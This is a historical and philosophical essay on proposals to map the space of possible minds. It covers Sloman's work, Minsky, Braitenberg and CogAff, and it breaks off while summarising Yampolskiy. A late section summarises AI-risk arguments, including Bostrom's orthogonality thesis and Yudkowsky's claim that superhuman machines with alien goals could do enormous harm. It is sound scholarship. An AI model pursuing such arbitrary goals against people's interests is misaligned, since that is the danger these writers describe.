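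McCarthy came closer to Sloman when he divided a mental quality into parts. He wrote that human self-consciousness includes at least knowing facts about one's own body, observing one's own thinking, and knowing that one is among many beings with beliefs and wants. A program can have some of these but not others, so he called many programs "partially self-conscious".

McCarthy and Sloman differed over emotions. McCarthy thought it would be a bad idea to give machines any, since people already have enough trouble working out their duties to other people and to animals. He assumed that designers could leave emotions out. They can do so with bank machines and thermostats, but if Sloman was right, they may not be able to with a robot that has many motives and little time.

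### Minsky's society inside the head

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described variety within a single mind. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), he wrote that a brain has no single, central way of working. In a later web revision, he suspected that a head contains "perhaps as many as a hundred different kinds of computers", each with its own architecture and job, such as recognising faces or hearing words. He thought these had accumulated over some four hundred million years of evolution. In his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he developed this into a theory that a mind consists of many small agents, each too simple to count as a mind.

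If Minsky was right, comparing whole minds may be the wrong place to start. A person and a dog could share many parts but differ in a few others and in how the parts use one another. Each person would also contain many of the designs that a map of minds has to cover.

Minsky thought that these parts barely understand one another. Each small part of a mind does so few things that they may not correspond to anything another small part does. Human languages, by contrast, are hard to translate because their words have so many meanings.

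### Would intelligent aliens think like us?

A few months later, Minsky (1985) predicted in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that people and aliens will be able to converse, provided the aliens want to, because both will have faced the same problems and so will think in similar ways. This is the main argument from those years that possible minds, or at least intelligent ones, vary less than one might expect. Freitas, by contrast, had argued the year before that conversation between species depends on their sentience quotient, his measure of processing speed per kilogram.

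Minsky gave two reasons, which he called economics and sparseness. The economics argument starts from the fact that every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials. Fifty features of a scene can combine in about a quadrillion ways. A creature that remembered only whole scenes would never see the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. If it divided scenes into objects, some combinations would recur and it could start to predict what will happen. Goals would similarly help it decide how to use its time. Minsky thought that any intelligent alien would therefore use symbols for objects, causes and goals, break hard problems into easier ones, and make plans.

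Minsky's idea of sparseness is that when simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical, because there are too few simple processes to produce many near-copies. His evidence came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They set out to list all possible Turing machines, beginning with the smallest sets of rules, and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their data, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one, which Minsky regarded as the basis of counting. He concluded that any mind that evolves by trying simple processes first will discover the same arithmetic as ours.

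Arithmetic is also very hard to alter. As a schoolboy, Minsky tried and failed to invent numbers with three signs instead of plus and minus. Leaving out the number 4 doesn't work either, because 2 and 2 must have a sum, and whatever replaces 4 turns out to be 4 under another name.

Minsky called his arguments "very weak", and they do have a gap. He claimed that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or unthinkably complicated, yet he described an exception himself. If 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 has to be zero, and 4 plus 5 makes 3. Minsky dismissed such systems as useless for keeping track of real things, but people use one whenever they read a clock, on which five hours after ten is three. Clock arithmetic is no more complicated than the ordinary kind, though it doesn't work for counting objects. So simplicity alone does not lead every mind to ordinary arithmetic,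 and having things to count must be part of the reason minds arrive at it.

The experiment's results also depended on the kind of machine. In the early 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Starting from a single black cell, some rules make a black row longer at every step, much like Minsky's counting machines. Eight other rules all draw the same pattern of nested triangles, because they differ only in how they treat arrangements of cells that never occur. This is good evidence for Minsky's principle that simple processes often have identical results, but it weakens the claim that counting is special, since someone who searches these machines finds the triangles as easily as counting.

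Minsky's two essays are consistent only if how similar two minds, or two parts of a mind, are depends on the problems they share. Small parts of one brain do different jobs, so they need not have anything in common. Aliens and people both have to count, plan and explain changes, so they may arrive at the same ideas. The evolution of eyes suggests that a shared problem narrows the range of solutions, but not always to one. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a single lens, as Minsky would expect. Insects dealt with many of the same problems by evolving compound eyes, which have hundreds or thousands of small lenses.

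Minds that share an idea may use it in different ways. A pocket calculator and a child with an abacus get the same answer to every sum, though their architectures are different. Agreement about numbers could be enough to begin a conversation with an alien, but it would leave most of Sloman's questions about the alien's mind unanswered.

Minsky also restricted his claim from the start. He defined intelligence as the ability to solve new, hard problems quickly, such as those involved in building spaceships. This excludes coral reefs and beavers, whose skill at building dams depends on inherited machinery. He allowed that the argument might hold only for early stages of mental evolution, and that sparseness must fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in all kinds of ways. It is still plausible that evolved problem-solvers probably share some basic ideas about things, causes and quantities,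 but this claim covers only one region of the space of possible minds and gives no reason to think that the whole space is small.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg describes fourteen kinds of imaginary vehicle, each more complicated than the last. The simplest has one sensor connected to one motor. If the sensor responds to heat, the vehicle speeds through warm places and slows down in cold ones, as if it liked the cold.

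The next vehicles have two sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each driving a wheel. The more light a sensor receives, the faster its motor runs. In Vehicle 2a, which Braitenberg called a coward, each sensor drives the wheel on its own side. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 8 and the right sensor reads 5. The left wheel then turns faster than the right, so the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp, and slows down as it reaches the dark.

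Vehicle 2b has the same parts, but the wires cross. With the lamp in the same place, the right wheel now gets the 8 and the left wheel the 5. The vehicle turns left towards the lamp, speeds up as the light gets stronger, and hits the lamp at high speed. Braitenberg called this vehicle aggressive. If the signals slow the motors instead of speeding them up, a vehicle with uncrossed wires turns towards the lamp and stops in front of it, which he described as love.

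Braitenberg chose these words as a warning as well as a joke, since everyone can see that the vehicles contain only what their designer put in. Cosma Shalizi writes in his review of the book that Braitenberg adds complications until mental descriptions become irresistible. Shalizi also cites Braitenberg's law of "uphill analysis and downhill synthesis", which holds that designing a mechanism is easier than inferring it from its behaviour. An observer who saw only the coward's movements might credit it with a memory of past injuries or a map of safe places. McCarthy would accept the word "wants" for such a vehicle if it helped someone predict what the vehicle would do. Braitenberg's examples show how easily an observer who uses the word can come to expect machinery that is not there.

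Smart (2020), in *Planet Braitenberg*, attributes the vehicles' behaviour to the interplay between a simple control system and well-placed sensors and motors. A narrow description of the kind Doyle wanted would include only the fact that a stronger input signal makes a particular motor run faster. Readers couldn't infer from this that Vehicle 2a avoids lamps, because that also depends on where the sensors point and where the lamps are.

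The vehicles also provide a test for Sloman's discontinuities. A coward and an aggressor look like different kinds of creature, but a builder can get from one to the other by small steps. If each sensor drives both wheels, the builder can gradually shift the signal from the near wheel to the far one. The vehicle turns away from the lamp less and less sharply, stops turning at the halfway point, and then begins to turn towards it. So a striking difference in behaviour does not prove a gap between two designs. Later vehicles have parts that earlier ones lack, such as switches that can form a memory, and those additions fit Sloman's idea better.

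Braitenberg's series is a single path through the space of possible minds, since he could have added the parts in another order.

### How the proposals compare

| Author | What counts as a mind | How to compare minds | What the author leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloman (1984) | He draws no single line and studies all behaving systems | By their abilities and the mechanisms behind them | The search for one boundary between minds and other things |
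| Doyle (1982, 1991) | Any narrowly realised theory, including a soda machine and the universe | By structure: the same, or a more detailed version of the same | Descriptions that depend on the world outside the agent, and theories that nothing could realise |
| McCarthy (1983) | Anything whose behaviour is easier to understand in terms of beliefs and goals | By which mental qualities each has, and to what extent | Qualities that a machine's structure and behaviour do not warrant |
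| Minsky (1984–86) | A society of simple parts; an intelligent one solves new, hard problems quickly | By the ideas and methods they share | From intelligence: stones, plants, coral and inherited skills |
| Braitenberg (1984) | He gives no definition, and shows when mental words become tempting | By wiring, and by what it makes a vehicle do in given surroundings | Designs that nobody could build |

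Little in these texts suggests that the authors knew one another's proposals. Doyle's 1982 report cites Minsky, but for his work on computation and memory, and does not list Sloman, McCarthy or Braitenberg in its references. Doyle wondered in the report whether anyone else shared his view that the field should study every possible organisation for a mind. He left that remark in the 1991 version, seven years after Sloman's paper, although he may just not have updated it. The references in McCarthy's August draft are to works by Dennett, Newell, the logician Robert Kowalski and the philosopher John Searle, and to two of his own papers. Those in Minsky's essay on aliens are only to Hans Freudenthal's book on a language for talking to them and two programs by Douglas Lenat.

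Short lists like these are weak evidence of what people had read, especially in popular articles. McCarthy and Minsky had known each other since the 1950s and had started MIT's AI group together. But the similarities could have arisen without any borrowing. Doyle and McCarthy both drew on Dennett's idea of explaining a system by its beliefs and goals, and Doyle and Minsky both used Turing machines, which AI researchers learned about as students, to think about minds.

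## How was the 1984 proposal received, and how did Sloman develop it?

Sloman's 1984 paper seems to have left few traces in its first fifteen years. It appeared in *The Mind and the machine*, which Ellis Horwood and Halsted Press published in a series on AI, although the papers came from a philosophy colloquium. A Japanese catalogue lists 33 libraries that hold the book. Reviews are hard to find, but that is true of many conference volumes and is weak evidence of how many people read the paper.

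The fullest account of Sloman's reputation is a 2014 essay by Margaret Boden in the collection that Wyatt and colleagues edited in his honour. Boden credits him with trying to outline the space of all possible minds, but she cites chapter 6 of his 1978 book for it. Her reference list includes about thirty items by Sloman but not the 1984 paper. She had known him since 1962 and worked with him at Sussex, so the paper probably wasn't widely known as a landmark if she left it out.

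In Boden's view, Sloman's work was recognized late because it didn't fit the fashions of the time. His research on vision suffered first. In the late 1970s, David Marr at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was developing a theory that vision works upwards from the image to a description of surfaces and their positions in three dimensions, with little help from what the viewer knows or wants. Sloman's POPEYE, by contrast, used many kinds of knowledge at once. Marr's approach came to dominate the field, and Sloman lost his funding.

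Sloman's interest in whole minds was unusual too. Boden names only a few others who modelled the mind as a whole, such as Simon, Anderson and Minsky, and says even they mostly studied cognition, not motives or emotions. Younger American researchers also tended to dismiss any theory without a working program. Many philosophers thought science was irrelevant to philosophy in principle, and Sloman had told them in 1978 that they would soon be incompetent if they ignored AI. When Boden was preparing a collection on the philosophy of AI in the late 1980s, one of the publisher's advisers wanted her to drop Sloman's paper on motives and emotions as "irrelevant", but she kept it in.

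Boden is sympathetic to Sloman, whom she calls a very dear friend, and she once chose his approach to mental architecture as the most promising work in cognitive science. But the later recognition she describes doesn't depend on her opinion. In 2002 the American defence research agency DARPA invited him to a small workshop on cognitive systems. The European Union funded two large robotics projects that drew on his ideas, and British computing researchers voted to make "The Architecture of Brain and Mind" one of seven grand challenges for their field. This recognition was for his work on emotion and on the architecture of complete minds, and it doesn't show that people had taken up the task he set in 1984, of comparing many kinds of mind.

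### Ignored, or a catalyst?

Sloman told Ball (2022), "My impression is that my thinking about these matters has largely been ignored." He had formed this impression over nearly forty years in the field. He found the neglect understandable because real progress is slow, difficult and too risky for researchers whose institutions keep assessing them by citations, funding and new demonstrations.

Ball thinks Sloman is wrong, and reports that several leading AI researchers now suggest the paper had "a catalytic effect". He doesn't name them where he makes the claim, or say which research the paper set off. At least two AI researchers cited Sloman's idea in the decade before Ball wrote. Yampolskiy began his 2014 paper with it, and Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, credited Sloman with a "great phrase" and said he loved the idea. Both wrote thirty years or more after the paper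 came out. Their remarks are evidence that the phrase and the question lasted, but they don't show that the paper made any research happen sooner, as a catalyst would.

The two judgements also differ in scope, since Sloman's was about his thinking on minds in general, which includes a large programme of research, and Ball's was about one paper's effect on people who think about AI. Both can be right if many people liked the idea but few worked on it, which would fit Ball's remark that the mapping of possible minds has hardly begun.

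### Why so few people took it up

Ball offers two explanations. The first is that the disciplines Sloman needed were far apart, but researchers did work across them. The cognitive studies programme at Sussex had combined AI with philosophy, psychology and linguistics since the 1970s, and Marr's theory of vision interested neuroscientists as well as programmers. Marr made detailed claims that both groups could check with their own methods, whereas Sloman's 1984 paper proposed a survey that they would have to carry out.

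The second explanation is that interest in expert systems collapsed. These programs apply a large set of rules collected from specialists, for example to diagnose an infection. Companies had invested heavily in them in the mid-1980s, and the lull after the collapse lasted into the early 1990s. According to Ball, talk of machine minds came to seem like hype.

The dates don't fit this explanation very well, because Marr's followers had pushed Sloman's vision research aside before the boom ended. Sloman also had some influence during the boom. He helped persuade the organisers of the Alvey Programme, the British government's scheme for computing research, to support work on vision and neural computation as well as expert systems. More years of investment in expert systems would not necessarily have led anyone to compare whole minds, since each system does one narrow job.

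New kinds of AI may have mattered more. In the second half of the 1980s many researchers turned to neural networks, which store what they learn in the strengths of connections between simple units. At MIT, Rodney Brooks built robots with no central model of the world. Each layer of control connected sensors to motors to produce one simple behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering, and a higher layer could override a lower one.

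A survey of possible minds should have benefited from both, since the earlier survey of mechanisms had hardly covered such designs. But their supporters often presented them as replacements for programs with explicit descriptions and plans, and Sloman had taken many of his examples from such programs. Anyone who thought AI had been mistaken for twenty years had little reason to map the designs it had produced.

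Sloman was still arguing with this school in 2009, when he complained in the subtitle of a paper on human-like robots that an "over-emphasis on embodiment has held up progress". Boden took his side in her essay. She wrote that work in this tradition, from Brooks onwards, favours instant control by short-lived signals over longer-lasting processes and structures, and neglects the many designs between simple reaction and full planning. This criticism is fair to Brooks's early robots, which could not make a plan and use it later. It is less clear that they held up progress, because they could move around a cluttered room much faster than robots that stopped to update a model.

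The lack of a program is probably the best explanation. Newell's Soar and Anderson's Act*, two architectures for human thought, gained lasting groups of users while the fashions for expert systems and neural networks came and went. Their designers gave other researchers a program to run and human behaviour to compare it with, but readers persuaded by Sloman in 1984 had nothing comparable to start from.

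### From computation to control

In "The Mind as a Control System" (1993), Sloman argued that it is more fruitful to think of a mind as a control system than as a computational one. A mathematician can write out a whole computation as a list of formulas on paper, which causes nothing to happen, whereas a mind has to make things happen at the right time in a world that also changes on its own. Sloman accepted that computation may be one of the ways a mind does this.

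His simplest example was again the thermostat, which has two internal states. The bend in the metal strip changes with the temperature of the room, so it works a little like a belief. The knob stays where somebody set it, and the thermostat acts to bring the room to that temperature, so the setting works a little like a desire. Each state can change without the other, and the heater's behavior depends on both.

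A mind has many such states at once, and they can change separately and affect one another. In Putnam's table of rules, by contrast, the whole creature is in one state at a time. Sloman also thought that a mind can change in more ways than an ordinary control system. A thermostat's designer fixes its parts and the connections between them, and only a few quantities vary afterwards. A child learning to read gains new kinds of state and new ways for one state to control another.

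Control states also last for different lengths of time. Dean Petters, in his chapter in Wyatt and colleagues, adapted a diagram from Sloman's 1995 work that sorts them into three groups. The long-lasting states include personality, skills, love and grief. Moods, beliefs, plans, joy and fear are in the middle group, and physical events in the nervous system are the shortest. A long-lasting state can work by producing shorter ones, as when love for a child produces a moment of fear near a busy road.

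This change of emphasis gave Sloman more ways to compare systems. Two systems can store the same information and carry out the same calculations but differ in which of their states can interrupt, start or stop the others. Having an attention filter, as described in his theory of motives, is a difference of this kind.

### Judging a design against a niche

During the 1990s Sloman began to describe two spaces: design space, the range of possible architectures, and niche space, the range of sets of requirements that an architecture may have to meet. In biology, a woodpecker and a caterpillar may share a tree but occupy different niches, because they need different things from it and face different dangers. An engineer's list of requirements for a machine is a niche in the same sense.

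Nobody can judge a design without knowing its niche, as two imaginary cleaning robots illustrate. The floor has 40 patches, each of which takes a minute to clean. The Wanderer has no memory and picks a patch at random every minute. It often returns to patches it has already cleaned, so after t minutes an average of (39/40)^t of the floor is still dirty. After 120 minutes that is about 5%, or two patches. The Mapper follows a map and cleans all 40 patches in 40 minutes. But it needs 120 minutes to make a map, and it has to make a new one whenever somebody moves the furniture.

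| Niche | Wanderer | Mapper | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat where the furniture stays put and the owner wants a quick job | About 95% clean in 120 minutes | All clean in 40 minutes | Mapper |
| A nursery school where children move the furniture daily, and the floor must be 95% clean within 130 minutes | Usually finishes in about 120 minutes | Has barely started cleaning after 130 minutes | Wanderer |
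| A clinic where staff move the furniture daily, and every patch must be clean by morning | May leave a patch dirty however long it runs | All clean in 160 minutes | Mapper |

The floor and the furniture behave the same way in the nursery school and the clinic, but the better design differs because people need different things in each place. If someone moves the furniture on a fraction p of days, the Mapper takes an average of 40 + 120p minutes, which is faster than the Wanderer's 120 minutes as long as p is below two-thirds.

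Sloman wanted researchers to look for trade-offs like these instead of asking which design is best. Such trade-offs are a better reason than the 1984 arguments for refusing to rank minds on one scale. A partial order can compare abilities, but it counts a map as an advantage wherever the robot works. In some niches an extra mechanism can be a burden, because it takes time to run, materials to build and energy to maintain. The Mapper, for example, would do better in the nursery school without its map.

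Animals have to meet several conflicting requirements at once. Sloman and the biologist Jackie Chappell compared species that are competent soon after birth, such as horses, with species that start out helpless. A foal can't spend months learning to use its legs. According to Boden's summary of their account, later abilities in helpless species build on earlier ones under the influence of the environment, and the same genes can lead to different behaviour. That suits an animal whose inherited genes could not be adapted in detail to its surroundings, but it works only if the parents, who are part of the niche, feed and protect the young while they develop.

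Niches also change when designs do. If foxes evolve better hearing, rabbits have to meet a new requirement, and any change in the rabbits alters the foxes' niche. In the work he later called meta-morphogenesis, Sloman asked how this process could keep producing new kinds of information processing over the history of life.

He also distinguished several ways of moving through design space. An individual can learn and grow, a population can evolve, and an engineer can take a machine apart and rebuild it. These routes do not reach the same designs. A mouse cannot acquire a human architecture by learning, though mice and humans evolved from a common ancestor. An engineer can replace a robot's entire control program overnight, a change no animal could survive. Distance on a map of minds therefore depends on the route, a point the 1984 paper lacked. Two designs may be close for an engineer but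 far apart for evolution.

### Three layers and nine cells

Sloman's other main development was CogAff (short for "cognition and affect"), a scheme for describing architectures. In *can we design a mind*, the slides of a talk, he said he expected such a scheme to work because he thought the space of possible designs has a structure that people can understand and that limited what evolution could produce. He was replying to the view that evolved minds are random tangles of mechanisms that happen to pass on genes, and that nobody will ever understand them. He called CogAff a "first approximation" to the structure of the space of architectures that could evolve.

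The scheme has three layers:

- Reactive mechanisms respond at once to a trigger, by an innate or learned reflex.
- Deliberative mechanisms represent things that are not happening now, such as possible actions and their results, and compare them.
- Self-monitoring mechanisms, for which Sloman's term was "meta-management", keep track of the system's own thinking and can redirect it.

Three columns, for perception, central processing and action, cross these layers to form nine cells. The columns run through every layer because perception and action can be simple or sophisticated. For example, a toad snaps at a small dark moving shape, while a person looking at the same shape may see a fly that will probably land on the jam. Another person may see that a friend is annoyed by the fly, which requires some concept of annoyance.

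The table has entries for an orangutan and the Mapper. Orangutans cross gaps in the forest by using their weight to bend a tree or branch the right way, and Chappell reviews research on this in a chapter of the collection for Sloman. The entries are illustrations and do not come from Chappell or Sloman.

| Cell | Orangutan crossing a gap | The Mapper |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive perception | It feels a branch give way. | A sensor in the bumper registers a touch. |
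| Reactive processing | The slip triggers a stronger grip. | A rule says: if the bumper is pressed, back off. |
| Reactive action | Its fingers tighten. | The wheels reverse. |
| Deliberative perception | It sees which trunks would bend far enough. | It recognises a doorway by matching it to the map. |
| Deliberative processing | It compares swaying this tree with a longer way round. | It compares routes and chooses the shortest. |
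| Deliberative action | It rocks the trunk in a series of well-timed swings. | It drives the route one stretch at a time. |
| Self-monitoring perception | Disputed: it may register its own doubt about a route. | It measures how badly its readings fit the map. |
| Self-monitoring processing | Disputed: it may notice that it is getting nowhere and start again. | It concludes that the map is out of date and makes another. |
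| Self-monitoring action | Probably empty. A person might keep a straight face. | Empty. |

The nine cells are headings under which to describe a mind, and most of what matters is the detail under each heading and the connections between them. Counting filled cells would rank the Mapper above the ape, because eight of the robot's cells are certainly filled and only six of the ape's are. But the robot's entries are certain only because people can read its program, and they are very thin. Its only information about its own thinking is one number.

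One important connection is what Sloman called an alarm system. It takes in signals from all parts of the architecture, looks for simple patterns that suggest danger or opportunity, and can rapidly redirect everything else. For example, an orangutan that hears a crack overhead should stop comparing routes at once. The alarm system accounts for being startled, which the attention filter could not explain. In the later scheme, alarms acting on reactive mechanisms produce the oldest emotions, such as sudden fright. Deliberative mechanisms make it possible to be anxious about something that might happen or relieved that it didn't. Emotions such as grief and infatuation involve losing control of one's own thoughts, so they need the third layer, which gives a system some control over its thoughts in the first place.

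Boden uses the layers to compare species. She describes insects as mostly reactive and chimpanzees as largely deliberative, and says that adult humans also have a rich supply of self-monitoring mechanisms. The word "mostly" matters because honeybees learn a good deal about what they see, and biologists may yet find that some insects compare possible actions. Such a discovery would not invalidate the layers, because they classify mechanisms, and a species can turn out to have one that nobody expected.

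### Which words apply to which minds

A passage from Sloman's website, reproduced in Conscious Robots' *Aaron Sloman* (2007), describes "consciousness", "emotion", "belief" and "intelligence" as "partly confused" cluster concepts. Like "understand", each covers a cluster of abilities with no agreed core. Some philosophers wanted to abolish these words, but Sloman did not. He thought that people could make them more precise by working out which states and processes a particular architecture can support.

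He compared this with chemistry. People distinguished metals, salts and airs long before they knew about atoms, and some of their categories were confused. A theory of how atoms are built and combine explained why certain kinds of substance exist, and added kinds that nobody had named. In the same way, a description of an architecture should generate a set of concepts for the states that architecture can be in.

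Programmers already use concepts that apply only to systems with certain architectures. "Thrashing" can describe an operating system but not a thermostat, which has no memory to move data in and out of. Similarly, a creature can be embarrassed only if it can represent itself and what others may think of it. Following Sloman, Boden distinguishes the sorrow of a dog that misses its dead owner from human grief. Someone who loves another person develops many motives concerned with that person's interests, and in grief these keep interrupting other thoughts until the mourner has gradually dismantled them.

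"Conscious" could split into several more exact terms. One might mean that a creature uses information from its senses to control its movements, another that it can think about things it is not perceiving, and a third that it can attend to its own perceptions. An adult human is conscious in all three ways, and a housefly in the first but perhaps not the others. People may also divide up the meanings differently for different purposes, since an anaesthetist and a robot designer need different distinctions.

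None of the three definitions settles whether the fly has any experience, but Sloman had an answer. According to Boden, he identified qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the blueness of blue, with intermediate structures that an information-processing system creates while it perceives. A system with self-monitoring can notice and report some of these structures, while a fly may have them without being able to notice them. This account is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks an experience is by definition something its owner is aware of, since they would consider an unnoticed quale a contradiction. But the proposal about words does not depend on this account, because knowing that being startled and grieving depend on different mechanisms makes the word "emotion" clearer whatever the truth about experience.

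### Can anyone test the scheme?

One objection to the nine cells is that they fit everything, so someone could draw a suitable diagram whatever biologists found out about orangutans, for example. Each cell can be full or empty, which allows 512 patterns. If all nine are full, there are 72 possible one-way connections between them, and each may be present or absent. That makes about 4.7 × 10²¹ ways of wiring the cells together, without counting differences in what each cell does.

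Sloman replied that CogAff is a scheme for describing architectures, rather like a grammar, and is not itself a theory of how any creature works. A grammar of English allows false sentences as well as true ones, and that isn't considered a flaw. Only claims about particular architectures within the scheme can be tested against evidence. He proposed one such architecture for adult humans, H-CogAff, which has all three layers, the alarm system and the filter. The reply is sound as far as it goes, and it follows his 1978 argument that explaining what is possible is a proper part of science. But he had also said in 1978 that a good explanation should not allow too much. CogAff has trouble meeting that standard because it excludes very few architectures, whereas a grammar is useful because it excludes most strings of words.

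H-CogAff makes more definite claims, and researchers have tested it in two limited ways, the first of which was to build part of it. The robot nursery, which existed only as a specification in 1991, became a working program called MINDER. Its simulated nursemaid moves about the nursery, feeds babies, patrols a ditch, builds fences, and takes any baby that falls into the ditch for first aid. It will put a very hungry baby back in its cot if another is about to fall. Boden reports that when the nursemaid has more babies to look after, its motives compete more, in a way comparable to anxiety, and it does its job less well.

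MINDER did worse with more babies, as Sloman's argument about limited attention predicts, and this result answers the complaint that he had only an imagined scenario. But a nursemaid with no filter would also do worse with more babies, so the result is weak evidence for this design in particular. Comparing MINDER with a rival design in the same nursery would be a stronger test. Sloman's group published the tools for such work as a free toolkit called SimAgent, which researchers elsewhere used. Sloman suspected that more would have used it if it had not depended on POP-11, a programming language that was going out of fashion.

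The second kind of test examined how much H-CogAff can explain. Petters used it to account for six kinds of lost self-control, including momentary fear, murderous rage, long grief and self-deception. He followed Sloman's view that psychological theories are often shallow because psychologists consider too few kinds of case. For comparison, he used an existing survey that sorts theories of emotion by five components of emotion, such as feelings and behaviour, and by seven phases, from the first evaluation of an event to telling others about it. Each family of theories covers only part of the resulting 35-square grid. Even together, they leave out non-emotional thinking, which a person needs to regain control.

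A theory that explains fear, grief and self-deception with one set of mechanisms has an advantage over three separate theories, provided that evidence could refute it. Petters fitted his explanations to cases that psychologists had already described, so those cases could hardly have refuted H-CogAff. A new prediction would be a stronger test. For example, if grief works by interrupting deliberation, people in mourning should do worse at tasks that require them to hold a plan in mind, while practised skills such as riding a bicycle should suffer much less. Other theories of grief might predict the same, but a clear failure of the prediction would count against H-CogAff.

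Nobody has programmed the whole of H-CogAff. Boden thinks that detailed thinking about mechanisms is valuable before a program exists, and she is right that MINDER came out of such thinking. But architectures are hard to compare without a program, because two people can read the same diagram and imagine different machines. In another chapter of the same collection, the computer scientist Brian Logan asks how one could verify that two systems have equivalent architectures. He treats an architecture as a language that defines the basic operations a program can call on and whatever happens automatically. One can then state in formal logic which changes of state the architecture allows. Logan does this for several existing agent programs. To do it for H-CogAff, somebody would first have to decide exactly what each cell does.

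## Did AI risk writers take the idea of a space of minds from the 1980s work?

In the 2000s another group of writers began to place minds in a space. They feared that machines much more capable than people could do enormous harm, and they argued that nobody can predict what such a machine would want by imagining a very clever person. They called the range of minds that people could build or that could evolve "mind design space". The term resembles Sloman's "space of possible minds", but of eight works that used such ideas between 2006 and 2014, only Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* definitely cites him, and much of that paper is about how many minds there are, which was not Sloman's question.

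### The human dot

The best-known map is by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who described it in a chapter called "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". Yudkowsky (2006) is a draft of that chapter, which Oxford University Press published in a 2008 volume. One tiny circle on the map contains all humans. A larger circle, still tiny, contains all biological life, and the rest is minds in general. The whole map lies inside a bigger space of optimisation processes, which search through many possibilities and end up with the few that work. Natural selection belongs in the bigger space but outside the circle of minds, because it produces complex machinery without thinking.

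Yudkowsky's blog post *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) redraws the map with different regions. Humans are a dot inside a region of "transhuman" minds, which are possibly much cleverer than us but still recognisably people. Around that is a region of "posthuman" minds that transhumans might grow into, and beyond it are AIs too strange to count even as posthuman.

He gave a biological reason for making the dot so small, which is that members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much. The usual argument imagines a mental mechanism that needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. If the genes are independent, only one person in 1,024 has all ten, so natural selection can hardly favour the mechanism until most of the genes are common. Complicated mechanisms therefore tend to be present in nearly everyone or in nobody.

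The post also compares people with petunias. Both use ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years because so much else in a cell depends on it. Two AI designs need not share any such inheritance, so they might differ more than a person and a petunia do. A reader, Phil Goetz, agreed that the space is very large but rejected this argument for it. He wrote that ATP synthase is only a building block, and that *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu share the word "the". His objection is a good one by Sloman's standards too, since two systems can share a part and organise everything else differently.

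Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, used the same picture to introduce a claim about goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he asks readers to imagine all human minds as "a small and fairly tight cluster" in the space. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains are nearly identical in structure. An AI need not be in the cluster, and might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Stuart Armstrong, also at Oxford, defended the thesis in a 2013 paper, and Bostrom restated it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

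The philosopher David Chalmers came closer to Sloman's interest in varied abilities. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) examines the argument that machines will design better machines, which will design better ones still. Chalmers first assumes that one measure of intelligence applies to every system, then shows how to do without it. The argument needs only one ability that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability, such as skill at programming. If each generation is 10% better at programming than the last, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as good as the first. Other abilities will improve too if they rise with programming skill. Chalmers points out that this need not happen in every possible system, only in "a subset of architectures" that we can build.

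### Who cites Sloman?

The remaining work in the table, *The Hidden Pattern* (2006) by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, has a chapter on kinds of minds. "Open" marks an unanswered question.

| Work | Does it cite Sloman's 1984 paper? | What it says about the space | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, *The Hidden Pattern* (2006) | Open | It sorts minds mostly by their relation to a body | The eight kinds say little about how a mind plans, remembers or chooses |
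| Yudkowsky, "Positive and Negative Factor" chapter (2008) | Open | Humans, and all life, occupy a tiny part | The description of the map names no earlier author and no mechanisms |
| Yudkowsky, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) | No, nor any other 1980s proposal | The space is too large for safe claims about all minds | Any list of the ways in which designs differ |
| Chalmers (2010) | Not where he introduces "intelligence space"; otherwise open | We might be at a limit or a local peak, though he doubts it | A survey of the architectures in which abilities rise together |
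| Bostrom (2012) | Not where he introduces the space; otherwise open | Humans form a tight cluster, and goals can vary freely with intelligence | Differences of mechanism, apart from a few constraints on which goals a system can have |
| Armstrong on orthogonality (2013) | Open | It defends the orthogonality thesis | Open |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Open | It restates the orthogonality thesis | Open |
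| Yampolskiy (2014) | Yes, for the task, the discontinuities and fifteen ways of dividing minds | It is infinite, and humans are a trivial part of it | Doyle, McCarthy, Minsky and Braitenberg; how mechanisms explain abilities |

AI risk writers could have been influenced by the 1980s work without citing it. Blog posts have no reference lists, and people can pick up a phrase like "the space of possible minds" in conversation without learning who wrote it. Goertzel co-edited the volume for which Yudkowsky wrote a long paper in 2002, so the two could have exchanged ideas without any published record. A resemblance does not show borrowing either, since Doyle had proposed a science of all possible minds two years before Sloman's paper appeared.

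Someone working from Sloman's paper would probably have kept some of its unusual terms, such as "behaving systems" or "discontinuities", and Yudkowsky's post has neither. Yudkowsky (2002) already wrote about "minds-in-general", and the framework he named for that paper came from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Their work is also a likely source for his claim that members of a sexually reproducing species are much alike. This evidence only slightly favours a separate origin for his map, because a writer can borrow a picture and describe it in new words.

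### Minds as whole numbers

Yampolskiy explicitly draws on Sloman. His opening paragraph summarises Sloman's paper, including its neutral term, its virtual machines and its rejection of both a continuum and a dichotomy. His reference list misstates the title as "The Structure and Space of Possible Minds", so a later paper that repeats this error probably took the reference from Yampolskiy rather than from Sloman.

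He then treats every mind as software, by roughly these steps:

1. If minds are wholly material, accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible.
2. A simulated mind is a program, like any other AI.
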